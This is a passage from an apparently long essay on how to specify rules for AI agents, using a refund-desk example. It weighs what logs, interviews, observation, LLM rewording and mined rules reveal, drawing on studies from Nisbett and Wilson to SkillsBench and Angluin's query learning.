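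A full analysis is also slow. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* allows three to six months and typically uses more than 15 experts. For a refund desk, a few of the questions are enough. Asking "What could go wrong if the money goes to a different card?" would very likely prompt the supervisor to mention phone calls. Refund work is mostly reading and typing, so clerks may leave out less than surgeons do.

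### Reasons that people get wrong

The supervisor leaves something out, but people also give sincere explanations that are false. The best-known evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. They asked shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. In another experiment, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They explained that it was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

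Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the causes of their choices and instead work out a plausible reason, much as an outsider would. In several of the experiments, people who had only read a description of the situation guessed the same reasons that the participants gave.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion a good deal. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the researchers could see an effect by comparing groups, while each participant had experienced only one condition. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reporting a thought while having it, which people do fairly well, from explaining a choice afterwards. More recently, Ben Newell and David Shanks suggested that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose their stockings. Someone who compares the pairs from left to right, and switches whenever the next one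 seems at least as good, will end up with the rightmost pair without using position as a reason.

Despite these objections, I think a clerk who thinks aloud during a case is a better source than one who explains the case a week later. It also matters whether the answer to a "why?" question is about the outside world or the speaker's own mind. When the manager says that refunds wait for Monday because the bank checks for fraud only on weekdays, someone can phone the bank to confirm it. A clerk who explains why he refused a particular late return is reporting on his own mind. The clerks who accepted fewer returns from customers writing in another language may honestly believe that language had nothing to do with it.

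*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) compares people's stated reasons with their choices. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney and, after five sessions, scored how much each of eight features had influenced them. The researchers compared these scores with a statistical model of the choices. The two differed most for the participants who answered most consistently, who relied on very few features but reported several more as important. The differences between groups were only just significant, and a feature can matter to someone without deciding many cases. Still, a policy based on these participants' own accounts would be more complicated than the one they follow.

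An analyst can find out whether a feature matters by showing stakeholders two cases that differ only in that feature, as with the translated messages in the refund agent's goal tree.

### Criteria that appear only with results

Sometimes people can't state a criterion because they haven't formed it yet. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool picks the checks that best match those marks.

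In one study, nine practitioners graded the outputs of a model that had to extract well-known people and things from tweets. As they graded, they redefined their criteria and changed which ones they wanted, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Several went back and changed earlier grades. One of the two participants who graded before choosing criteria found rules that weren't in the model's instructions. A participant who had started with criteria regretted it and told the researchers, "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first".

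This is circular, because people need criteria to grade but find their criteria by grading. The nine volunteers may have had unusually loose criteria because they were working on somebody else's tweets. But refund managers will have the same problem, because an agent makes mistakes that clerks never made. Suppose a draft reply tells a customer that a faulty heater was "entirely our fault". The manager immediately wants a rule against admitting liability. No clerk ever wrote such a sentence, so the log contained no sign of the rule and she had never thought of it.

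A separate test in the same paper suggests it's worth having people choose the criteria. It compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that generates criteria without asking anyone. For a model that wrote product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For a model that summarised medical calls, both tools caught the same number of bad outputs. The researchers chose the criteria themselves, and two of them graded all the outputs, so they knew the material far better than a typical user would at the start.

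Keswani and colleagues later found something similar over a longer period. About half of their 404 participants relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went by. Their choices alone don't show whether they were working out what they thought, which would make the later answers the better guide, or getting tired and taking short cuts, which would favour the earlier ones.

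The remedy is to show people drafts early and to regrade the old cases whenever a criterion changes. Knowing when to stop is harder. If the manager reads 20 drafts without wanting a new rule, up to one in seven later drafts could still prompt one, at 95% confidence, by the calculation used earlier for rare cases. After 100 such drafts, the limit falls to about 3%.

### Answers that change with the day and the wording

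People don't always apply even fixed criteria the same way twice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same kidney questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In one pair, the first patient would gain 25 years of life, had waited five years and could work ten hours a week after the transplant. The second would gain 20 years, had waited seven and could work 30 hours. They also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Across all sessions, 63% of the answers favoured the first patient.

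In the larger of two studies, 52 people gave their own most common answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs of patients, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the main reason for the changes. They were least consistent when their other answers implied that they saw the two patients as nearly equal, as the noisy-choice model predicts.

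At an 86% rate, two answers from the same person to the same question will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). If the refund company asks a supervisor once about each borderline return, it will record the wrong policy for about one in seven. Asking three times on different days and taking the majority answer lowers this to about one in 19, provided that her lapses are independent and her view stays the same.

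Some people's views change over time. Keswani and colleagues used the same design with more participants over three to five sessions, and found that people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. The 153 participants who were unstable in every respect also changed how much weight they gave to each feature. For this group, a model trained on one session usually got worse at predicting choices over time. Averaging their answers would mix old opinions with new ones. Keswani and colleagues point out that the right treatment depends on why someone changed, and that choices alone don't reveal the reason. An analyst therefore has to ask, despite the problems with asking people for their reasons.

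The participants were members of the public judging imaginary patients, and most people who started the larger study didn't complete three valid sessions. A supervisor with a written policy is presumably more consistent. But people are also inconsistent in decisions that don't involve kidneys. Boerstler and colleagues cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their answers.

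Wording can also change people's answers. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of people said the country should not *allow* public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should *forbid* them. An analyst listing what an agent must not do should probably ask about each prohibition both ways. If the answers differ, the analyst can take that as a sign that the person has no firm view yet and go through some concrete cases with them.

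### People nobody asked, and people with reasons to keep quiet

An analyst can do all of this well but consult the wrong people. NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") is a series of surveys of software practitioners. In the round that Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues published in 2017, which covered 228 companies in ten countries, nearly half of the respondents listed incomplete or hidden requirements among their most serious problems, more than listed any other problem. The survey measures what practitioners blame when projects go badly, and it can't separate needs that a customer forgot from the needs of people who were never consulted.

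The London Ambulance Service shows how much harm the second kind can do. In October 1992 it began using a computer system to choose which ambulance to send. The official inquiry found that ambulance crews had little involvement in writing the requirements. The system needed almost perfect information about where each ambulance was and what it was doing, and the crews had to supply much of this by pressing buttons in the right order. Under pressure they sometimes pressed the wrong ones or none, and some took a different vehicle from the one assigned to them. The system lost track of the fleet and sent several ambulances to some calls and none to others. Within two days the service had returned to a partly manual system. The inquiry also blamed a rushed schedule and poor testing, so better interviews might not have saved the project. But a few crew members could have told the designers how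 people used the buttons and the vehicles.

In Jackson's scheme, the designers were wrong about the environment. The refund company could easily make the same mistake if it asked only managers how supervisors approve refunds.

People may also withhold knowledge on purpose. *Unknown knowns* (2011), a short paper on tacit knowledge in requirements engineering, includes knowledge that people withhold for personal advantage. The refund clerks have an obvious motive, because the better they explain their work, the sooner the agent can replace them. The supervisor has a milder motive, because she won't want to admit that she approves some refunds without reading them.

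Better questions don't help much when people have a motive to hide or misrepresent what they do. It makes more sense to talk to people in different roles separately, compare their accounts, and verify what they say where possible. If the system records when a supervisor opens and approves a case, a six-second gap is better evidence of how she reviews cases than her assurance that she reads everything. The company should also tell the clerks what will happen to their jobs before it interviews them, because otherwise they will probably assume the worst.

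### What watching people work can and cannot catch

In *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation* (1993), the computer scientist Joseph Goguen and the linguist Charlotte Linde argued that interviews and questionnaires depend too heavily on what people can put into words. They recommended recording and analysing how people interact at work, which can reveal tacit knowledge that people would not think to report. Because this takes much effort, they suggested keeping the most detailed methods for the parts of a system that matter most.

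Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues, in *Knowns and Unknowns*, provide a fair test, because the company they studied had already asked its users a great deal. DNV, which certifies ships, was replacing the software that its surveyors use during inspections. The developers had held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors and ran user tests with them every two or three months. The researchers then spent more than 80 hours following seven surveyors around ships, and found several things that the developers didn't know:

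- Surveyors discussed difficult problems by phone and used the chat function only for simple ones. DNV had introduced the chat to capture exactly those difficult conversations.
- They spent much of their time building good relations with the captain and crew, who could open hatches or hold up work for them. One surveyor put it at half his time.
- They wrote up faults during short, unpredictable breaks. The application needed too many taps for this, so they took photographs and made notes by hand.

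Surveyors simplified their work when they described it in interviews, and some considered its social side irrelevant to developers. An observer who watched 400 cases at the refund desk would see about 16 of the phone calls.

But observing surveyors didn't always explain their decisions. One surveyor decided within minutes of boarding to check all the lights certified for explosive surroundings, and he found numerous faults. When asked why he had checked them, he mentioned experience and a few clues, and said it was a gut feeling. The researchers could list clues that surveyors use, such as fresh paint or a tense crew, but these fall far short of a rule that an agent could follow.

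Observation also misses some of the same things as a log. An event that happens once in 500 cases has about a 45% chance of never occurring in the 400 cases. People who know they are being watched may behave better than usual, so the supervisor may read every case that week. Observation also misses customers who gave up and stopped writing. And it can't find the criteria that people form only when they see the agent's output, because the agent doesn't exist yet.

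In a few days of watching, Sporsem and colleagues uncovered important facts that months of asking had missed. They didn't measure what share of the missing requirements they had found, or whether the new software improved. A refund desk would be easy to watch for a few days, since an observer needs only a place to sit.

### Having a language model reword the request

Using a language model to predict what people left out takes much less effort. In *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions*, Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues (2026) asked 26 students and professionals to write five requirements each for a new code editor. GPT-4o then rewrote the requirements based on each person's age, gender, education and experience, and the participants compared the two versions.

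They typically rated the new version "better" on all four scales: how well it matched their intent, how readable it was, how clearly it gave the reason, and how unambiguous it was. For 43% of the 130 requirements, they said the model had added something they considered important but hadn't written. For 35%, they said the new version helped them understand their own need. They found factual or logical errors in only seven requirements.

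The participants gave all of these ratings themselves, and they knew which version the model had written. Nobody compared the new requirements with an independent record of what the participants needed, or built anything from them. The 43% is therefore hard to interpret, because someone who reads a sensible extra detail may recognise a need they had all along, or may simply find the suggestion agreeable, like the salon owner whose booking process the interview bot wrote. Nisbett and Wilson's participants also readily accepted a plausible account of themselves.

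The ten more experienced participants reported six of the seven errors, or 12% of their 50 requirements, while the other 16 reported one error in 80 requirements. Unless the model happened to make fewer mistakes for beginners, the beginners missed most of its mistakes, and they are the people who most need this kind of help.

A company could test whether a stakeholder's approval is reliable by adding a few invented details to the model's draft. If the draft for the refund desk includes, say, a made-up 48-hour wait before any refund above $50, and the manager approves it as something she forgot to mention, her approval of the other details is weak evidence that they are correct.

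## Studies that compare inferred and human-written specifications

The refund company's log contains nothing about what staff would do on a Saturday, and its supervisor forgot to mention the phone calls. To decide where to spend its time, the company would want to know how many required rules and how many false ones each source yields for the same work. Researchers have rarely measured this. They have compared machine-made rules with human-written ones, but usually either the machine saw no records of people working or nobody interviewed the people. The results are still useful if we keep track of what information each set of rules was based on.

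### Contracts from programmers and from Daikon

In programming, a *contract* is a set of conditions, or clauses, attached to a piece of code, such as what must be true before a procedure runs and what the procedure guarantees afterwards. Programmers who use Eiffel, a language with built-in support for contracts, write them along with the code. *A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) compares such contracts with those that Daikon, the generate-and-check miner, inferred from running the same code. The study used 25 classes (bundles of data and the procedures that work on them), some from widely used libraries and some written by students. Daikon produced more than 19,500 clauses.

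Daikon generated about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but it found only about 60% of the programmers' own. Around a third of its output was wrong or irrelevant. To see what these averages mean together, take a class for which programmers wrote 10 clauses:

| | Programmers | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant clauses | 10 | 50 |
| Wrong or irrelevant clauses | A few at most | 25 |
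| Relevant clauses that only this source found | 4 | 44 |
| Share of the 54 relevant clauses found by either | 19% | 93% |

Daikon does much better by this count, but the count gives every clause the same weight. Wei, Furia and colleagues (2011) complained in *Inferring Better Contracts* that inferred contracts tend to be simple assertions that programmers find easy to write themselves. The four clauses that Daikon missed are probably harder, because Daikon can report only properties that fit its templates. A similar miner at the refund desk might produce 50 true statements about amounts and dates, such as "no refund exceeds the order price", and still have no template for "a supervisor has read the case".

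The 19% also understates what programmers know, because they wrote down what occurred to them while coding and nobody asked them what else had to be true. An interviewer with a list of questions would surely have got more than 10 clauses per class. In *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines*, a blog post about the study, Meyer (2009) hints only that people and machines are good at different things. The figures support that, but they don't show how a miner compares with a proper interview.

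### Mined rules and documentation rules in 200 Java projects

A relevant rule may still be useless for finding bugs. In *How Effective are Existing Java API Specifications for Finding Bugs*, Legunsen, Al Awar and colleagues tested 182 hand-written rules about Java's standard library and 17 rules that other researchers had mined from large traces. They ran the tests of 200 open-source projects while a monitoring program checked for violations.

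The researchers inspected 652 violations of the hand-written rules and a random sample of 200 violations of the mined ones. At least two people classified most of them. When the researchers believed a violation was a bug, they sent the project's developers a proposed fix, and the developers made the final decision. This process took about 1,200 hours. Developers accepted 76 of the 95 reported bugs, rejected three, and had not yet responded to the other 16.

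The table leaves out 22 violations that the researchers couldn't classify.

| | Hand-written rules | Mined rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rules monitored | 182 | 17 |
| Violations classified | 640 | 190 |
| Violations that pointed to a bug | 110 | 4 |
| False alarms | 530 (82.81%) | 186 (97.89%) |
| False alarms for each real one | 4.8 | 46.5 |
| Rules that found at least one bug | 11 (6%) | 3 (18%) |

The last row overstates how well mining did. The researchers dropped 206 of the 223 mined rules before the experiment because some were too large to understand, some concerned libraries that few of the projects used, and others demanded a fixed order for unrelated calls. Only three of the 223 rules were useful, or about 1%, although a few of the dropped rules might have found bugs too. The hand-written rules had already found three of the four bugs that the mined rules found. Mining therefore found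 only one new bug, and the developers of the affected project hadn't yet replied.

Still, even for rules that people wrote, more than four-fifths of the violations were false alarms. The cleanest comparison in the study is a rule that appeared in both collections in nearly the same form, which requires a program to check that a list has a next element before fetching it. The hand-written version had a false alarm rate of 97.4%, and the mined version 98.1%. Programs often establish in another way that the list isn't empty, for instance by checking its length, and then fetch the element safely. Both versions of the rule require one way of avoiding an error and ignore the others. The refund desk's rule "phone the customer before using a different card" would raise the same kind of false alarm once customers could confirm through a secure form, whether the company had found the rule in its log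 or heard it from the supervisor.

People also judged the importance of their rules poorly. The researchers who had written the 182 rules graded each by how serious a violation would be. Rules graded "error" had a false alarm rate of 91%, compared with 77% for those graded "warning". Three years later, Legunsen and colleagues repeated the experiment with hand-written rules on 18 larger projects. This time "error" rules had a lower false alarm rate than "warning" rules, 80% compared with 88%. The overall rate was about 86%, slightly higher than in the first experiment.

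The people who wrote the rules by hand read the documentation of four Java packages and formalised sentences containing words like "must", "should" and "it is better to". They did not question the library's designers or users, so the rules are not elicited specifications in the usual sense. When the developers of the 200 projects did get a say, they sometimes knew of exceptions. One rejected a fix for unsafe access by several threads because the violation occurred during setup, and his library promises thread safety only after setup.

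Finding bugs is also a narrower purpose than telling an agent what to do. Of the hand-written rules, 119 never raised an alarm, and when the goal is to find bugs, they only slow the tests down. But a new agent may need a rule that nobody has broken. In the company's log, all 40 refunds to a different card followed a phone call, so a monitor that checked for the call would have found no violations. An agent without that rule could still send money to a fraudster.

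### Context files for coding agents

Many software projects now contain a *context file*, often called AGENTS.md, that coding agents read to learn how the code is organised and how to work on it. Developers can write this file themselves or have an agent generate it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds.

The researchers needed projects whose developers had written a context file, and found 12 with suitable records of past changes. From 5,694 proposed changes they built 138 tasks, each with tests that check whether the agent's code works. Four agents attempted every task once without a context file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file the agent had generated with the command its maker recommends. The researchers also tried generated files on 300 tasks from SWE-bench, an established set drawn from popular projects that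 had no context files.

| Comparison | Average change in tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Generated file against none, SWE-bench | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Generated file against none, new tasks | −2% | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against none, new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |
| Developers' file against generated file, new tasks | About +4.4% | 0.038 |

Neither the developers' files nor the generated ones clearly helped the agents, and the generated ones made them over 20% more expensive to run. An earlier abstract reported "no improvement" from either, while the latest version adds that the developers' files outperformed the generated ones. That difference has a p-value of 0.038, which is not significant after the usual correction for four comparisons. The gap is 7% in the paper's introduction but 4.4% when calculated from the averages in its results.

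The agents did follow the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. The files also led agents to run more tests and read more of the code, which explains the extra cost. Most files include an overview of the code, but agents still took about as many steps as before to reach a file that needed changing, presumably because they can find their way around a project on their own.

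Two features of the study's design made it hard to measure the value of a good context file. First, the tests check whether the code works, but much of what developers put in these files concerns how they want the work done. An agent that ignores a project's conventions but produces working code still gets a full score, just as an agent in τ-bench can skip the customer's confirmation without losing points. Second, many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so the researchers had a language model rewrite them with precise specifications. This was necessary for fair scoring, but the rewritten descriptions already answered many of the questions that a context file might have answered.

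The experiment's main limitation for comparing data with elicitation is that the agent wrote its files from the project's code and documentation. It had no record of how developers work, such as which proposed changes they rejected or what they asked for in reviews. The experiment therefore compares what people chose to write down with what a model can find in the finished product. At the refund desk, the equivalent would be a model writing the instructions after reading the company's website and payment software. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit their files to requirements that an agent can't find in the project, such as unusual conventions.

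### Skills from experts and from models

Human knowledge appears much more useful when agents lack the knowledge that a task requires. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects 87 tasks from fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Each task comes with tests and one or more skills written by people who know the field. The study ran 18 combinations of a language model and the software that turns it into an agent, three times per task, with and without these skills. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points.

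One task gives agents records of river flow and asks which measuring stations have a flood risk. Without the skill, agents tried various statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. They passed 68.5% of the time with the skill, which names the distribution that the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose. A capable agent can apply any of these methods, but it can't tell from the river data which distribution the profession has agreed on.

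On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also tested skills that the model wrote for itself. One session read the task and wrote a skill without solving the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. The table shows pass rates in percent.

| Agent | No skill | Model's own skill | Expert's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
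| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The researchers' inspection of selected runs makes it harder to attribute the losses of 8 to 12 points to the machine-written instructions. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the second session never opened the generated skill, so its content doesn't explain why these agents did worse than with no skill. A few missing runs also lowered the scores, by at most about three points. With Claude Code, both sessions shared a single run, and writing the skill sometimes took effort away from the task.

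Some generated skills did cause harm. For a task about a scanned object, the model wrote a skill that labelled the coordinates as millimetres and converted them. Both runs used it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The expert's skill included a warning against assuming millimetres. Ten days later, the maintainers changed the test to also accept the millimetre reading. The model's guess was apparently defensible, but the model did not know which reading the task's author intended.

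The first version of *SkillsBench* reported two figures that people often quote, a gain of 16.2 points from expert skills and no benefit on average (−1.3 points) from self-generated ones. It used older models and a simpler procedure, in which the agent wrote down what it knew and then carried on with the task. The tasks have also changed since then, so the drop to about −10 points doesn't show that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which compares methods for improving skills, warns that scores from different versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable.

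The measured gain from expert skills is optimistic because contributors had to submit tasks that become significantly easier with a skill, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. The researchers also took their skills from the best quarter of those they had rated. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents with skills from the same benchmark under more realistic conditions. Performance fell substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which skills to load and find them among irrelevant ones.

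More text from experts isn't always better, either. Skills of ordinary length raised the pass rate by 21.5 points, while the longest raised it by 0.7, though only five tasks had skills that long. Expert skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would do. An interviewer who writes down everything the refund staff say could cause the same problem.

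As with the context files, we can learn very little about mining from these experiments, because the models had no records of anyone doing the work. They wrote their skills from the task description, the files they could see, and their general knowledge. When models did receive traces and outcome labels, in Trace2Skill, their skills beat a human-written one on average. SkillsBench is good evidence that expert knowledge is useful and that a model can't simply make it up, but it doesn't test how much of that knowledge a model could recover from the experts' logs.

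### Teaching by showing and by telling

Psychologists have compared the two sources more directly, with people as both teachers and learners. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, had participants teach each other concepts in a live online game, some using only demonstrations and others only language. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, the researchers varied the complexity of the concepts and found that language worked better for the complex ones.

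A second experiment tested why language had an advantage. The teachers could no longer see features such as colour and shape, which made teaching with language much less effective but did not do the same to teaching by demonstration. The advantage of language therefore seems to come from naming the features that matter, whereas a learner who sees demonstrations has to work out which features those are.

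A supervisor can state the approval rule in one sentence. Suppose a clerk instead demonstrates it with two refunds, paying one of $180 immediately and taking one of $240 to the supervisor. The limit could be anywhere between those amounts, and the learner can't be sure that the amount was why the clerk went to the supervisor, because the second customer may also have had a newer account or a more expensive product. Each further demonstration narrows the possibilities a little.

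*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar experiment with artificial agents that had to develop their own way of communicating. Demonstration worked better than language on easy tasks but worse on harder ones.

Teaching through language also had problems in an earlier game, described in *Show or Tell?* (2020). Many teachers immediately told the learner which objects were the most valuable ("pink circles") but mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless. The supervisor who explains approvals but forgets the phone calls makes a similar omission. Teaching through language also suffered more than demonstration when teacher and learner couldn't see the same things. An agent that reads only the case file has this problem when a clerk tells it to watch out for customers who sound nervous.

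These demonstrations were made to help a learner, unlike most office logs. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026), some participants moved across a grid of coloured tiles to complete a task, and others did so to show someone else how the task works. Those showing the task went back over their steps 1.38 times on average to make a point, compared with 0.10 times for those just doing it. They also visited a greater variety of tiles. A log of people doing their jobs lacks these hints, so language may have an even larger advantage over a log than over a demonstration. But a log can contain thousands of cases, while the teachers in these games had little time. The concepts were also artificial, and the teachers knew them perfectly, whereas few supervisors know all the rules of their own work that well.

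### Choices against stated rules and preferences

A different test is to infer a specification from someone's choices, ask the same person to state one, and see which the person prefers. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) did this with a service that transports donated food. Someone has to choose which organisation receives each donation, and distributing food fairly may require longer trips. The researchers wanted the people affected to settle this trade-off, so each participant built a model of their own views, and the models voted on where a donation should go.

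Participants chose between pairs of organisations that differed in features such as distance and need, and a program learned a model from these choices. They also built a model themselves by writing explicit rules that assigned points to the same features. Most of those who compared the two models felt that the learned one represented them better.

This fits the finding in Keswani and colleagues' kidney study that people describe their own choices as more complicated than they are. Of these studies, this one is also the closest to the refund company's question, because both specifications came from the same person and concerned the same decision. But only a small group took part, and each participant was the only judge of their own model. The choices were also answers to a researcher's questions rather than records of how the service had distributed food, so the program couldn't pick up old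 habits or prejudices from past decisions. The experiment compares two ways of asking people, and its result favours asking about cases over asking for rules.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) used real behaviour. Twitter ranked posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning likes, replies and similar reactions, so it inferred what users wanted from their past behaviour. The researchers collected posts from users' own feeds, both as Twitter ranked them and in chronological order, and asked the users whether they wanted to see each post.

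Ranking by engagement showed users more angry posts and more hostility towards their political opponents than chronological ranking did. Users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm selected. The engagement data was plentiful and recorded real behaviour, but it was the wrong data for finding out what people wanted to read.

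The researchers then built a third feed by ranking the same posts according to what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but users' answers were biased towards posts from their own side, so the feed may also have reinforced echo chambers. It also had an unfair advantage, because users had already rated the posts it ranked, whereas a real service would have to predict ratings for new posts. Nobody in the study used the third feed in daily life.

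The refund company would face this choice if it had to decide between customers' thumbs-up ratings and their considered opinion of what makes a refund policy fair. If asked a day after a refusal, some customers might agree that the company had been right. But customers are also likely to describe a fair policy as one that favours people like themselves.

### How closely the studies match the question

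The studies differ so much that averaging their results would be meaningless. The table shows what each side had to work with.

| Study | What the machine inferred | What people supplied | Result | How closely it tests data against elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polikarpova and colleagues | Contracts, from runs of the code | Contracts they wrote while programming | Five times as many relevant clauses from Daikon, but only 60% of the programmers' own; a third of the output wrong or irrelevant | Fairly closely: real traces and the code's own authors, but no interviews |
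| Legunsen and colleagues | Rules about the order of calls, from large traces | Rules that researchers took from documentation | 97.89% false alarms for mined rules, 82.81% for hand-written ones | Partly: real traces, but nobody asked a stakeholder |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Context files, from code and documentation | Context files by the projects' developers | No significant gain from either; developers' files slightly better than generated ones | Poorly: no records of people working |
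| Li and colleagues (SkillsBench) | Skills, from the task and the model's own knowledge | Skills by people who know the field | +16.6 points from experts' skills, −8 to −12 from the models' | Poorly: no records of people working |
| Sumers and colleagues | Concepts that human learners worked out from demonstrations | Explanations in words | Language better for complex concepts | Fairly closely, but with artificial concepts and deliberate demonstrations |
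| Lee and colleagues | Models of people's views, from choices between pairs | Rules that the same people wrote | Most preferred the learned model | Closely for one person's views, but the choices were also answers to questions |
| Milli and colleagues | A ranking of posts, from engagement | Ratings of the same posts | Engagement favoured angry posts that users didn't want | Closely for preferences, though not for rules or procedures |

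A direct test would need two teams at a single workplace, one working from the log and the other interviewing the staff, with neither seeing the other's results. The stakeholders would then judge all the proposed rules in random order, without knowing where each came from. This would measure the precision of both methods, but recall is harder to measure because nobody has the complete list of required rules.

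The overlap between the two lists helps here, in the same way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose the interviews produce *a* required rules, the log produces *b*, and *c* of them are on both lists. The log then contains a share *c*/*a* of the interviewers' rules. If it contains the same share of all the required rules, their total number is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*

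If the interviews produce 12 rules and the log produces 10, with 6 on both lists, *N* is 20. Together the two teams found 16 different rules, so about four are missing from both lists. The interviews would have a recall of 60% and the log 50%.

The formula assumes that a rule's chance of appearing in the log is independent of its chance of appearing in an interview. This is doubtful at a refund desk. A rule about stolen accounts may be missing from the log because such cases are rare, and from the interviews because nobody has dealt with one for years. Rules like this make the estimate too low. Rules like the one about phone calls push the estimate up, because everyone makes the calls, so the log contains them but the supervisor omits them.

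## Using data and questions to correct each other

The supervisor forgot to mention the phone calls, but she would recognise them immediately if an engineer showed her the 40 cases in the log. She could also explain in a few seconds why nobody paid refunds at weekends.

Another year of logs would not show why payments are made only on weekdays, because more weekday payments would fit a closed office and a bank that checks for fraud only on weekdays equally well. One honest answer to "Would you have paid on a Saturday if the office had been open?" would distinguish the two explanations, since the answer would be yes if the reason was the closed office and no if it was the fraud checks.

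### Learning a state machine by asking

The same advantage appears in the theory of learning state machines. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) describes a learner that can ask a teacher two kinds of question. In a *membership query*, the learner asks whether a particular sequence of actions is allowed. In an *equivalence query*, it shows the teacher its current machine and asks whether the machine is correct. If it isn't, the teacher gives a sequence that the machine gets wrong.

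The learner treats two histories as the same state until it finds a continuation that is allowed after one and forbidden after the other. Here is how it would learn the approval rule from the supervisor. There are three possible actions: she approves, staff pay a small refund, or staff pay a large refund.

1. The learner asks about each action by itself. The large payment is forbidden and the other two are allowed.
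2. It asks what may follow an unapproved large payment. Nothing may, so it proposes a machine with two states, "fine so far" and "violation". This machine forbids large refunds altogether.
3. The supervisor rejects the machine because staff may pay a large refund after she approves it.
4. A large payment is therefore allowed after an approval but not at the start, so these must be two different states. After some more membership queries, the learner proposes a machine with three states, and the supervisor accepts it.

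The learner makes 22 membership queries and proposes two machines. One query is whether staff may pay two large refunds after a single approval. The formula and the table for this rule both allow this, although nobody decided that they should. If the supervisor says no, the learner learns a different machine.

Learning a machine with *n* states takes at most *n* proposals, because every counterexample reveals at least one new state. The total work grows polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. The blog post *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a later version in which the work grows only logarithmically with that length.

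A learner limited to fixed data has a much harder problem. Given a list of allowed sequences and a list of forbidden ones, finding the smallest machine that fits both is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. Pitt and Warmuth (1993), in *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated Within any Polynomial*, proved that if the smallest machine has *m* states, no efficient algorithm can guarantee one with fewer than *m*² states, or *m*³, or any other fixed power of *m*, unless P = NP. The problem is harder still without forbidden examples, because Gold's theorem then applies.

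But unlike Angluin's teacher, the supervisor doesn't know everything. She can probably answer most membership queries, but nobody can look at a large state machine and be sure that it is right about every possible sequence. Membership queries can't completely replace that check, because infinitely many machines agree with any finite set of answers. A practical substitute is to test the machine on random cases. If the supervisor agrees with it on all 300 cases in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it is wrong about at most 1% of such cases. This assumes that she makes no mistakes.

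### Choosing what to ask

A busy supervisor won't answer 22 questions about one rule, so the engineer should start with the most useful ones. A standard way to choose is by *information gain*, the amount by which an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty:

gain(*q*) = H(*R*) − Σ P(*a* | *q*) H(*R* | *a*, *q*)

Here *R* is the unknown specification, H is entropy measured in bits, and the sum runs over the possible answers *a* to question *q*. For a yes-or-no question with a reliable answer, the gain is

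−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of a yes. It is largest, at 1 bit, when *p* is one half.

Suppose the engineer is 95% sure that the company requires approvals and thinks there is a 30% chance that it requires weekday payments. Asking about approvals would gain 0.29 bits of information and asking about weekdays would gain 0.88, so the engineer asks about weekdays first. If the supervisor gave the right answer only 86% of the time, the gain from the weekday question would fall to 0.36 bits.

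Information gain does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. A mistake about approvals could harm the company far more than a mistake about weekdays, so the engineer should confirm the approval rule as well, even though the answer will probably be yes.

### Three mined rules and one supervisor

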